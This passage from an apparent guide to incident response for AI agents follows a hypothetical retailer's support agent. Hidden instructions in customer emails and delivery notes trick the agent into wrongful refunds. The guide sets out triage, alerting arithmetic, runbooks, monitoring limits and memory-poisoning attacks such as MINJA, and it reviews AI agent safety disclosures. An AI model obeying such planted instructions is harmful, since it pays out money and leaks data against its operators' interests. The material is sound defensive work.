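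CoSAI recommends triage by severity, blast radius (how far the damage could spread), regulatory exposure and effect on customers. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests asking whether sensitive data got out, whether the assistant changed records, whether the system is down, whether the incident is ongoing and whether the agent has broad permissions. Neither list includes whether staff can undo the action, which matters a great deal for an agent. The retailer may be able to cancel a refund before it settles, but it cannot recall an address it has emailed to a stranger.

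The retailer could use this scale:

| Level | Can staff undo the action? | Reach | Personal data | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fully | One order | None exposed | Within four hours |
| Medium | Partly, or at a cost | 2 to 20 orders | Exposed only inside the company | Within an hour |
| High | No | More than 20 orders | Exposed to an outsider | Within 15 minutes |
| Critical | A high-severity incident in which the agent is still acting | | | Stop the agent, then investigate |

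The incident's level is the worst rating in any column. Averaging the ratings would understate a serious leak with a small reach, and multiplying them would bring back the problems of the risk matrix. If the agent may still be acting on the same cause, the level goes up by one. Sending a single address to a stranger is therefore rated high, or critical if the agent might send another.

Severity should describe how bad the event would be if it were real. The responder should record separately how likely it is to be real, because a weak sign of a serious leak and clear proof of a small wrongful refund require different responses.

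### From register entry to responder

The next table has one row for each entry in the retailer's register. The responder starts with the severity shown and changes it as she learns more.

| Risk | Control | Record | Alert condition | First triage question | Starting severity | Who may stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refund | $200 limit; refund check | Email, order, amount, card, carrier status | Refund conflicts with tracking data, or is the fifth to one card within an hour | Do records the sender could not write support the refund? | Low | Engineer on duty |
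| Data leak through a reply | Replies go only to the sender; checks on some replies | Reply, sender, orders looked up | Reply contains an address from someone else's order | Has the reply gone out? | High | Engineer on duty |
| Poisoned memory or delivery note | Memory off; agent cannot edit orders | Changes to settings; text returned by lookups | Someone switches memory on, or a note contains instructions for the agent | Which runs have read the text? | Medium | Engineer on duty |
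| Over-broad credentials | Read-only access; lookup log | Sender, session, orders looked up | A run opens an order that isn't the sender's | Did any of the data leave the company? | Medium | Engineer on duty; head of security |
| Supplier model change | Fixed version; tests before a switch | Model name in each response | Name differs from the approved one | How many runs used the new model? | Medium | Engineer on duty; product manager |
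| Action outside the task | $200 limit; weekly review of 200 emails | Email, order, amount | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) | Engineer on duty |

In an example of the first row, a customer emails at 2:14 a.m. to ask when a pair of boots will arrive. Below the question is a long quoted conversation containing a one-line instruction to the support system to refund $160. The agent looks up the order, issues the refund and sends a reply. The refund check takes the order number from the tool call, finds that the parcel is on schedule for Thursday, and raises an alert. Because all three tool calls share a session identifier, the engineer on duty can open them together with the email.

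She starts with the triage question in the table. The tracking data does not support a refund, but a colleague may have promised one by phone, so she also checks the notes support staff added to the order. If she found a promise, she would close the alert as false and record why, so that somebody could add staff notes to the rule. She finds none, then reads the quoted conversation and discovers the instruction, which confirms that the alert is a real incident.

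The refund has not settled, it affects one order and no data has leaked, so the severity is still low. She then searches for the same line in other emails and finds it in four. The agent has already paid refunds on two of them, and the other two are waiting in its queue. Three orders are now affected, which makes the severity medium, and the two waiting emails raise it to high. She switches off the refund tool, which she may do without approval, and opens the runbook for wrongful refunds.

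If the boots had already arrived and the customer had claimed they were broken, the tracking data would not have contradicted the claim, and the language model behind the refund check might well have missed the attack. A filled-in cell may therefore cover only part of its risk. The retailer should note in this row that the tracking rule doesn't cover claims of damage.

### What an empty cell costs

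The last row has no alert because no simple rule can detect when an agent has misread an honest email. The retailer relies instead on its weekly review, which covers 200 of about 70,000 emails. The register allows for up to about 1,050 mistaken refunds a year, or 20 a week. At that rate, reviewers would find about one every four months. Customers are unlikely to report the others, since few people complain about receiving money they didn't expect. Under the plan in the register, reviewers will check 200 refunds a week instead of 200 emails, and should then find about one mistake a week.

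An empty cell under "record" is harder to notice because the alert rule exists, and someone may even have tested it on sample data, but it never fires on live traffic. An empty cell under "who may stop the agent" delays the response to an incident. At 500 refunds a day, the agent would issue about 40 more while an engineer spent two hours looking for a manager with the authority to switch it off. CoSAI's sample division of roles makes an engineer responsible for taking a model offline and an incident commander accountable for the decision, with legal staff consulted. That works during office hours, but at night the retailer should let the engineer act alone and explain the decision afterwards.

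### One real attack in a hundred alerts

Suppose the retailer is considering a classifier that would screen all 10,000 runs a day for prompt injection. It detects 90% of real attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Both figures sound good. With one real attempt a day, the classifier would produce on average

1 × 90% + 9,999 × 1% = 0.9 + 99.99 ≈ 101 alerts a day

of which 0.9 would be real, or about 1 in 112. Harmless emails outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them swamps the real alerts. Changing the two rates has very different effects:

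| Attempts detected | Harmless emails flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 101 | 1 in 112 |
| 100% | 1% | 101 | 1 in 101 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 2 | About 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of alerts from 101 to 11 a day, while perfect detection would barely help the person reading them. At ten minutes per alert, the daily work would fall from about 17 hours to less than two. Over a seven-day week, 17 hours a day is enough work for three full-time employees.

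A retailer without three spare employees will read only some of the alerts. If staff have time for 20 of the 101 and choose them at random, the chance that a person sees a given attack falls from 90% to about 18%. Reading faster is also risky, because someone who has just closed 100 false alarms will probably expect the next one to be false. The retailer also can't simply pause refunds while somebody checks each alert. One ten-minute pause would do little harm, but 101 pauses that didn't overlap would keep the refund tool off for most of the day.

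The retailer can reduce the load by checking the agent's actions instead of emails. If the agent pays 500 refunds a day, a check with the same error rates would raise about five false alarms. Reviewing the alerts would take less than an hour daily, and each real alert would concern money the agent had paid. The share of alerts that are real would stay near 1 in 112, because only about one injection in 20 leads to a refund. But the retailer would no longer see failed attempts, which can give early warning of a new trick, and it would need a separate check for leaked addresses.

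Requiring two warning signs before raising an alert can also reduce false alarms. If two independent classifiers each had the original error rates, both would flag about one harmless email a day and 81% of attempts. But classifiers that read the same text are seldom independent, so there would probably be more false alarms than this. CoSAI advises calibrating alerts against normal activity to limit false positives. For the retailer, this means running a new rule on a few weeks of ordinary email before it pages anyone.

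This arithmetic also shows why a buyer learns little from the claim that an agent "is monitored". A buyer should ask which actions the alerts cover, what share of successful attacks they caught in tests, how many alerts they raise each day and how many a person reads. The retailer might truthfully answer, "Automated checks cover every refund. In tests, they caught 20% of the refunds our agent had been tricked into paying. Staff read every alert within four hours." A buyer could use this answer to estimate losses.

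### Policy Cards

An engineer can change the software that runs these rules without updating the risk-to-alert table. Mavračić's Policy Cards, which put an agent's rules in a machine-readable file, are meant to prevent such mismatches. Each action rule specifies whether the software should allow, deny or escalate an action, depending on who takes it, on which resource and under what conditions. The file also specifies which events and fields to log, which thresholds trigger alerts, how long to keep the logs and how often to review them.

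The most detailed example is a bank's payment agent. It may pay up to 2,000 on its own if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted and the recipient isn't new. The payment goes to a person for review if the risk score is higher, or if the recipient is new and the amount is at least 1,000. Failed identity checks or a match with a sanctions list block the payment. A detector fires when there are more than three payments within an hour. The bank keeps logs for 90 days and reviews the detectors every 14 days.

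A program called a validator checks each file before the agent goes live. One test compares the evidence the rules require with the fields the system is supposed to log, which could catch the empty "record" cell automatically. If a refund rule depended on carrier status and nobody had listed it among the logged fields, the retailer could block the release. The validator checks only the file, so the retailer would still have to confirm that the live system fills the field.

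A valid file can also contain bad rules. The three rules printed in Mavračić's table don't cover a low-risk payment of 500 to a new recipient. They also both allow and escalate an otherwise ordinary payment whose location data doesn't match, so the enforcing software needs a rule for which result takes precedence. The bank's other rules, which the table omits, may settle these cases, but none of the main validator checks listed in the paper tests for such gaps or conflicts. The example also sets a target of no more than 1% of payments breaking the policy. For the retailer, 1% of 500 refunds a day would be five wrongful refunds a day, whereas the limit in its register is 20 a year.

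Writing the $200 limit in a Policy Card would not stop a misled agent either, because a hidden instruction can request a $160 refund, which is under the limit. The rule would have to require evidence from outside the email, such as a carrier record marking the parcel as lost. The paper describes separate gateways that block forbidden actions, but it also proposes that agents read and enforce their own cards. An agent misled by a hidden instruction is a poor judge of whether its next payment is allowed, so the retailer should put the check in the payment service.

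The paper offers no field trial of Policy Cards, and related proposals add only a little evidence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes policies that depend on an agent's whole sequence of actions, but presents no implementation or experimental results. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) tests a system that adds policy information to OpenTelemetry records and applies machine-readable rules while the agents are running. On a live online-shopping system with five agents, this approach prevented 98.3% of violations in 5,000 synthetic injection attempts, compared with 78.8% for checks at the boundary of each agent.

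This is encouraging evidence that software can enforce such rules quickly, typically adding a delay of about an eighth of a second. But the researchers tested their own design on synthetic attacks, and the headline figures don't include how often it blocked legitimate actions. With 10,000 emails a day, the retailer would need to know that rate before letting any such system block refunds automatically. The retailer could start using a validator for missing fields much sooner, because a mistake there would delay a release instead of a customer's refund.

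## What should a runbook say about containment, evidence and recovery?

When the engineer on duty opens the runbook for wrongful refunds, she has already rated the incident high and switched off the refund tool. The agent has paid a $160 refund for each of three emails containing the hidden instruction, and two more of these emails are in its queue. The runbook has to specify what to save, what to cancel, and who decides when the agent may pay refunds again.

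### The response cycle

The 2012 edition of NIST's incident-response guide, SP 800-61, described this work as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Eradication means removing the cause, such as the flaw that let the instruction through. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide's third revision, replaced the phases with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

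Improvement now happens alongside all six functions. In 2012, staff could usually resolve an incident in a day or two and discuss it afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want staff to share lessons as soon as they learn them. Before going home, the retailer's engineer should send the wording of the instruction to whoever maintains the refund check.

The guide defines incidents to include violations of an organisation's own security policies. The wrongful refund is therefore an incident even though nobody broke in, because it violated the retailer's promise about text in customers' emails.

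Nelson and colleagues deliberately leave out instructions for each step, which vary too much between technologies and change too often. They recommend written procedures for the most common incidents and for tasks that staff may need urgently in an emergency. CoSAI's framework supplies more of the detail for AI systems, in phases close to NIST's old ones:

| Phase | What CoSAI suggests for AI systems | What the retailer could do |
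|---|---|---|
| Preparation | List every model in use, with its owner and risks; settle who may decide what | List the agent's tools and keys, and the staff who can switch them off |
| Containment | Disable tools, return to an earlier model, or block malicious input | Switch off refunds and hold the queue |
| Eradication | Repair the data, model or prompts; replace keys | Make the payment service check the carrier's records |
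| Recovery | Test before restarting; restore service in stages and watch it closely | Restart with a low refund limit |
| Review | Reconstruct the timeline without blaming anyone; give each repair an owner and a deadline | Update the register, system card and test emails |

CoSAI's sample roles include communications staff as well as the engineer, incident commander and legal staff. Nelson and colleagues also include the owners of the affected systems and business processes, who know which service to restore first. For refunds, the owner is the head of customer support, who accepted the risk in the register and should decide when the agent may issue refunds again. Suppliers may also have a role, so the retailer's contract with the agent platform should specify whether the platform may shut down a service on its own initiative during an incident, and how quickly it must tell the retailer.

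### Stop first or copy first?

CoSAI recommends different containment measures for different architectures. Some of them destroy evidence, as the last column shows.

| Architecture | CoSAI's containment measures | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Check inputs, filter outputs, make answers less random | The old settings |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge past conversations | The poisoned memory and the conversation that planted it |
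| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data source, check what it returns | The document as the model read it |
| Agent with tools | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, remove excess permissions | Tool calls that were waiting to run |
| Agent with tools and retrieval | A combination of these | Any of these |

CoSAI also advises responders to make forensic copies before containment. If the retailer followed this literally, half an hour of copying would let the agent pay about ten more refunds, at its rate of roughly one every three minutes. The engineer was right to switch off the refund tool first, because doing so deletes nothing. She should make a copy before she resets a memory, deletes an email or edits a delivery note. A runbook can mark every step that deletes or overwrites something, so that responders know in advance which steps need a copy first.

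For the refund incident, she needs to save:

- the original emails, including hidden text and attachments
- the agent's standing instructions and settings
- the names of the model and harness versions
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- the replies the agent sent
- stored text that the agent read, such as delivery notes
- the queue and any failed actions waiting for another try

CoSAI's list also includes a copy of the model's weights. The retailer rents its model and cannot copy the weights, so it should ask the supplier to keep that version available until the investigation ends. The retailer should also record who handled each piece of evidence and when, in case a customer disputes the findings.

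CoSAI encourages investigators to use AI to summarise evidence, but warns that attackers can target those tools too. All five emails contain an instruction written for a language model, and an assistant that reads them for the engineer might follow it. She should use an assistant with no access to refunds, email or customer records.

### What changes when an agent acts

An agent works with delegated credentials, such as a key for the payment service. Switching off the refund tool in the harness leaves that key valid, so any other program that holds it can still issue refunds. The engineer should also suspend the key at the payment service, which blocks the agent's refunds even if switching off the tool fails. She can do this easily because the retailer gave the agent its own account. If the agent shared a login with support staff, suspending it would lock them out when they needed to cancel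 refunds by hand.

The two waiting emails will still start the agent. Its refund call will fail, but it may still tell the customer that the money is on its way. The harness may also store the failed call and try again when somebody turns the tool back on. The runbook should tell the engineer to move waiting emails to staff and to copy stored retries before clearing them.

An attack can spread from one customer to another through an agent's memory. In the MINJA attack, which CoSAI describes, someone with no special access uses ordinary queries to make an agent save false reasoning, which it later retrieves while answering somebody else. In CoSAI's playbook for this attack, responders isolate the suspect memory, send a snapshot to the security team, compare it with earlier harmless records, and then delete or relabel the bad entries. The retailer's agent has no memory, but an instruction in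 a delivery note can have the same effect. Restoring the order database may not remove the instruction, because any backup made after it arrived contains it too. Staff therefore have to find out when the text arrived before they choose a backup.

Some actions also end up in other organisations' systems. Once a refund has settled, the retailer can only ask the payment provider to reverse it or ask the customer to return the money. For each tool, the runbook should state how long staff have to undo an action and whom to contact once that time has passed.

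Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the failure, since a model can respond differently to the same email. If an email fools the agent one time in 20, a single rerun has a 95% chance of missing the failure, and ten reruns still have a 60% chance of missing it. With 60 reruns, the chance falls to 0.95^60, or about 5%. For the same reason, one clean rerun after a repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked, but 60 clean reruns are fairly good evidence that the failure rate has fallen below 5%. The reruns should use a test account so that they don't issue real refunds.

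### CoSAI's sample playbook

According to CoSAI, a playbook should cover the type of incident, its detection, triage and severity, containment, eradication and recovery, and communication. Its framework includes a sample playbook for prompt injection, which has five main steps:

1. Software scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates.
2. If the scan finds no injection, the playbook ends.
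3. Otherwise, the next action depends on the source. For user input, responders suspend the session and ask a person to review it. For web content, they filter or re-rank the retrieved documents. For the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline.
4. They alert the security operations centre and send it a trace of the event.
5. They log the incident.

In the retailer's case, the response could easily end at step 2. The retailer found the attack by comparing a refund with tracking data, but the scanner searches for known templates. If the attack's wording is new, the scan will find nothing, even though the money is gone. A playbook for injections should start from any credible alert, and a clean scan should not be enough to close the case.

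If the scan did recognise the instruction, the engineer would probably treat the email as user input and suspend the session. But that session would already have ended, because each email starts a new one that ends when the agent replies. Meanwhile, the three refunds would continue to settle and the two waiting emails would start new sessions. The branch that takes the agent offline applies only to an injection in the agent's configuration.

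The sample playbook also lacks a severity step, so one $160 refund and a leak of 300 addresses would get the same response. It doesn't tell responders to copy evidence before containment, contrary to CoSAI's own advice. The trace and the final log preserve some information, but by then somebody may have removed the document that contained the attack. The playbook has no recovery stage, so nobody has to test a repair or decide when the session or agent may return. It also omits messages to customers and assigns no owners or time limits.

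CoSAI's other sample playbooks contain several of the parts missing from its injection playbook, so an organisation that adopts only the injection playbook would lack them. In the playbook for stolen cloud credentials, responders disable keys, work out what data the attacker took, notify regulators and customers, and record the root cause.

The injection sample also departs from CACAO, the format it appears to use. CACAO is for security playbooks that organisations can share and that people or software can carry out. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, the specification from the standards body OASIS, lists eight playbook types: attack, detection, engagement, investigation, mitigation, notification, prevention and remediation. CoSAI's framework reproduces this list but labels its sample `incident-response`, which is not one of the eight. The sample also uses a step type called `decision`,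 although both documents list "if", "while" and "switch" steps for this purpose.

The step type is the more serious error because the specification requires authors to take step types from its list, but only recommends doing so for playbook types. The sample's action steps also lack the commands that OASIS requires. A person can still follow the sample, but software that enforces the specification would reject it. Someone searching a shared library for mitigation playbooks might also miss it because of its label. A correct label could have improved the content too, since OASIS requires every remediation playbook to include an activity that restores services. An author who chose that type would have had to write the missing recovery step.

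### A corrected runbook for wrongful refunds

CACAO has optional fields for a step's owner, its time limit and what to do if the step fails. The retailer can use the same fields in a plain document. This runbook is for high and critical incidents. The time limits run from when the engineer confirms the incident is real, except in the last two steps.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | If the step fails or runs late |
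|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch off refunds; if personal data has leaked, stop the whole agent | Engineer on duty | 5 minutes | Go straight to step 2 |
| 2. Suspend the agent's payment key | Engineer on duty | 10 minutes | Call the payment provider's emergency line |
| 3. Record the severity and page the incident commander | Engineer on duty | 10 minutes | The engineer acts as commander |
| 4. Move waiting emails to staff and hold stored retries | Engineer on duty | 15 minutes | Stop the whole agent |
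| 5. Cancel wrongful refunds that have not settled | Engineer on duty, from a staff account | 20 minutes | Ask the payment provider to hold them |
| 6. Copy the seven kinds of evidence to read-only storage | Engineer on duty | 45 minutes | Nobody deletes anything until the copy exists |
| 7. Search 90 days of emails, replies and delivery notes for similar text; list the affected orders | Head of security | 4 hours | Treat every refund that conflicts with tracking data as suspect |
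| 8. Check for leaked data and for notices owed by law or contract | Head of privacy | 24 hours | Outside counsel decides |
| 9. Decide whether to reclaim settled refunds, and write to customers | Head of customer support | 1 working day | The commander decides |
| 10. Remove the cause, issue a new key and rerun each malicious email 60 times | Head of engineering | 3 working days | Staff go on approving every refund |
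| 11. Restore refunds in three stages | Head of customer support | 1 week after step 10 | Go back one stage |
| 12. Hold the review; update the register, system card, alerts and tests | Incident commander | 2 weeks after full recovery | The register entry expires |

The engineer stops the agent before doing any paperwork, because the first two steps destroy nothing and the agent may still be making payments. The last column shows what happens if each step is delayed. For example, if nobody holds the review, the decision to accept the risk lapses, and every refund needs staff approval until the owner of that decision renews it.

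In the first stage of recovery, the agent pays only refunds that the carrier's records support, and staff decide on the rest. In the second stage, it can pay up to $50 without such records, and in the third, that limit returns to $200. Each stage lasts at least two days, and any confirmed wrongful refund sends the agent back one stage. CoSAI likewise recommends phased restoration, with closer monitoring and approval at key points.

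The response may cost the retailer more than the theft. The retailer loses $480 on the three refunds if staff recover none of the money. If approving a refund by hand takes three minutes, approving 500 a day takes 25 hours of staff time. That expense is justifiable for a few days because a trick that works will probably spread, but it is a good reason to reach the first stage of recovery quickly. If there were only one refund and no sign of others, the engineer could cancel it, save the evidence and leave the rest until morning.

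Time limits this short are only useful if the owners have the access they need. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving everyone with a role in the response the authority to carry out that role. For the first two steps, that includes every engineer on the night rota.

### Building the response into the agent

Even a well-prepared engineer needs minutes to respond to an incident. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident rules into the agent so that it can respond in seconds. Each rule names a tool, describes an incident in ordinary language and gives instructions for repairing the damage. After the agent uses that tool, it checks its surroundings and recent actions against the description. If it finds an incident, it carries out the repair with its own tools and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, to block similar plans in future.

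In one example, a coding agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Under the rule, the agent deletes the copy and checks for other exposed files. The new guardrail blocks later plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

The researchers tested three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. They used 750 risky coding tasks, 250 in a simulated home and 210 in a web browser. The agents refused or failed many of the tasks, so the results cover only those in which an agent caused an incident. Adding up the published categories gives these totals:

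| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 where repair was possible |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 of 143 (94%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 of 44 detected (98%) |

These rates are high, and checking and repair together took only 17 to 38 seconds on average. However, repair was possible in only seven of the 25 coding categories. The researchers treated the harm in the others, which included posting sensitive files online and deleting them, as irreversible. A leaked address is also irreversible, however quickly the agent notices the leak.

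In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues removed the repair instructions and let the agent work out its own response. The success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and responses took around 30% longer. This is the most useful result for someone writing a runbook because, although people are not language models, an engineer at 2 a.m. has a similar problem if she must work out what happened and invent a repair at the same time.

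The researchers also tested the guardrails by running the same samples of tasks in three rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none among 100 coding tasks, and from 67 to 5 and then to 2 among 100 household tasks. Because the tasks stayed the same, the improvement is better evidence that the guardrails prevent repeated incidents than that they stop new kinds of attack.

The system wrongly intervened in none of 85 safe tasks, but with so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5%, by the rule of thumb for results of zero. At 500 refunds a day, that would mean up to 18 mistaken interventions. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for unrelated reasons, so it may not have reached the actions that could trigger a false alarm. The checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

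A larger concern for the retailer is that a misled agent would be judging its own conduct, as it would if it enforced its own Policy Card. The tests included phishing emails and misleading web pages, but not an attacker who knew about the rules and wrote instructions to defeat the check. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, but that would not catch a misled agent that was confident.

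Automatic repair can also destroy evidence. One of the published rules tells the agent to close a phishing email and delete it from the inbox, with no instruction to save a copy. The retailer would do better to put a simpler rule in the payment service, one that holds the payment, saves the email and pages the engineer if a refund conflicts with the tracking data. This would be almost as fast, would preserve the evidence, and would not rely on the model that had just been fooled.

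### Testing the runbook

CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. It also suggests technical drills that test containment and recovery, simulated attacks, and whole-team exercises that include escalation and notices to regulators. Nelson and colleagues rate exercises as a high priority and suggest including important suppliers. Staff can discover in a discussion that nobody knows who may contact the payment provider, but they need a drill to find out that the switch for refunds doesn't work.

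The retailer could run a drill with dummy orders and a test payment card. Testers would hide instructions in ten emails and a delivery note. Because the agent ignores most injections, the testers would issue the refunds themselves from the agent's account to ensure there is an incident to respond to. They should run the drill during a night shift and have an engineer who didn't write the runbook respond. The incident commander should know about the drill so that nobody reports it to a regulator as a real incident.

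The invented results below show what to measure and how each result could lead to a change:

| Measure | Target | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first alert to confirmation | 4 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes, during which six more refunds went through | A second similar alert pages the engineer immediately |
| From confirmation to refunds off | 5 minutes | 22 minutes; her account could not use the switch | Give everyone on the rota access |
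| Kinds of evidence saved | 7 | 6; the mail system had stripped the hidden text | Save each email in its original form |
| Planted instructions found | 11 | 10; the search missed the reworded delivery note | Search for any request for a refund, not one phrase |
| Steps skipped or improvised | 0 | 2 | Rewrite both with the engineer who got stuck |

In the first row, the engineer confirmed the incident within the four hours allowed for a low-severity alert, but the agent kept making payments while the alert waited. The team should therefore record the harm done during each delay as well as its length. It should also continue the drill through recovery, because an engineer who overlooks the delivery note may switch the agent back on with the instruction still in the database.

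A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. A response that fails half the time would still pass all four quarterly exercises about 6% of the time. The retailer can't hold a full exercise every week, but it can test the refund switch weekly on the live system, with a dummy order, in about a minute. After 52 successes in a row, the switch's failure rate is probably below 6%. Testing on a copy of the system would be safer, but the engineer's account might have permissions there that it lacks on the live system.

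## How can a reader judge whether the documents are complete?

Staff can find a runbook's weak points by holding a drill, but a buyer or auditor usually has only the documents. The obvious way to judge them is to count what they leave out, as several research groups have done for AI companies. These counts are useful for finding subjects that developers avoid, but much less useful for judging the quality of what developers did write, or whether a risk listed in one document is followed up in the next.

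### Thirty agents, 45 fields each

For their index of AI agents, Staufer and colleagues screened 95 products, chose 30 and filled in 45 fields for each, or 1,350 in total. They used public information and, where they could, opened accounts or tried demonstrations, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Seven experts each handled particular fields for all the agents, so one person judged every stop mechanism, for example. A second person reviewed each entry. Developers then had four weeks to correct the draft. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% responded, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The entries describe the products as of December 31, 2025, so a buyer should recheck an entry before relying on it.

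Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmark results, bug bounties and known incidents. Across 30 agents, 135 of these 240 fields (56%) were empty. The paper reports 227 empty fields in total, so only 92 of the other 1,110 (8%) were empty. Developers who describe an agent's price, tools and interface often omit information about its safety.

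| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The retailer would probably build its support agent on an enterprise platform, the type with the most blanks. Staufer and colleagues explain that the companies selling these platforms treat safety mainly as compliance and data security, and leave customers to set up optional guardrails. Seven of the 13 platforms describe such options but no sandboxing. The blanks therefore mark work that the platform has left to the retailer, who may not know about it.

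Developers disclosed results from their own safety tests for only five of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing was available for 23. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to do this, including three that businesses use to automate work: HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The retailer's runbook depends on switching off refunds while replies continue, so the retailer should ask whether a platform allows this before signing a contract.

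### Figures that do not match

Accounts of the AI Agent Index differ in several places, including the number of empty fields. The Index's home page and the paper both give 227, while the University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement gave 198. The difference hardly matters, since 17% of fields are empty by the first count and 15% by the second.

A second discrepancy matters more because it changes the ranking. In the paper, enterprise platforms have the most missing safety information, at 66% against 60% for browser agents. In the Cambridge account, browser agents have the most, at 64% against 63% for enterprise platforms. Five browser agents with eight fields each cannot produce 64%, because 25 blanks out of 40 would be 62.5% and 26 would be 65%. The university probably used an earlier version of the data or sorted the agents differently. Both accounts support the conclusion that chat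 agents have the fewest blanks, but neither is a good basis for ranking the other two types. Cambridge also counts five agents with known incidents, while the paper counts eight.

The paper is inconsistent about system cards too. Its findings list four products with their own cards, namely ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the latter isn't among the 30 product names in the Index. The disagreement may come from whether a section of a model's card counts as a product's own card. The sample entry for Claude Code cites the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the risks evaluated and the safety results.

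Another mismatch may not be an error. A chart in the paper shows 21 agents with nothing in the safety evaluations field, but the text gives 25 as the number that disclose no internal safety results. Both could be right if the developers of four agents described their evaluations, which would fill the field, but didn't publish the results.

### "None found" is not "none"

Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they could find no public information, "none" where they confirmed that something does not exist, and "not applicable" where a field doesn't fit the agent. These distinctions are easy to lose, and even the legend of the paper's overview chart uses the same colour for "none" and "none found".

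Suppose that 40 of 100 developers pay for an outside safety test, and 30 of those publish the results. A researcher will record "none found" for the other 70, but anyone who takes that to mean "untested" will be wrong about ten of them. A buyer still has good reason to give those ten no credit, because unpublished results can't help anyone outside the company choose a supplier. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of what developers disclose after releasing a model, likewise treats a low score as a lack of publicly verifiable disclosure and not as evidence of misconduct.

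The buyer can learn more by asking the supplier which tests it ran. If the documents mention no test, the supplier may just not have thought to publish one. If it has had a month to answer and still names no test, it is much more likely that it ran none.

The same distinction matters in the retailer's own documents. "Memory: none" is a confirmed absence, because an engineer can check the setting. "Known incidents: none found" is the result of a search, so its value depends on who searched, where, and for how long. Staff reviewed 10,400 emails without finding a mistaken refund, and because they recorded that number, the retailer could work out that about 1,050 mistakes a year were still possible.

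Marking fields "not applicable" can also distort a score. *AGENT-O* (2026), a framework for documenting healthcare agents, leaves such fields out of the total, while *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which covers the automatic writing of model and data cards, gives them full marks. Suppose a card has 20 fields, of which eight are filled, four are blank and eight are not applicable. If every filled field earns full marks, the first rule gives 8 out of 12, or 67%, and the second gives 16 out of 20, or 80%. Under either rule, a developer who relabels the four blanks "not applicable" will score 100%. A reader should accept the label only with a reason beside it, because a field may apply in a way that is easy to miss, as the retailer learned when delivery notes turned out to work as a kind of memory.

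A reader also needs a rule for counting partly filled fields, because different rules can produce very different figures that are all accurate. In *AGENT-O*, 82.8% of 279 papers had incomplete reporting on governance and safety. Of these, 176 gave partial information and 55 gave none, so only about 20% of all the papers left the subject out altogether.

### What a full field can hide

Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with information in all eight safety fields. Its fields for the risks evaluated and for safety evaluations contain the same sentence, which refers to a section on misuse of agents in the Opus 4.5 card. The fields for outside testing and benchmarks also refer to that card. The section may well be informative, but counting filled fields gives a cross-reference the same weight as a set of results. HubSpot also has something to enter under testing, because a security firm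 ran a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the findings.

An entry's length doesn't show whether it is complete. The overview chart in the Index grades entries by word count, from "brief" for up to ten words to "detailed" for 50 or more. On that scale, fifty words about a culture of safety would rate higher than the seven-word rule "Staff must approve any refund above $200".

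Even an accurate score can mislead if the reader doesn't know how the developer obtained it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how three AI companies had reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the same as an earlier model, o1. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers used their recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's report didn't show.

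Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. The human scores for one of these tests came from a harder version, so that comparison is rough. Still, a reader can hardly judge how dangerous the model is without a comparison to human experts.

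### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models on 100 indicators. It does not score the agents that businesses build with those models. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Several match parts of a good system card. One covers whether the developer discloses how its safeguards correspond to the risks it has identified, and others cover a change log, major security incidents and a policy for reporting flaws.

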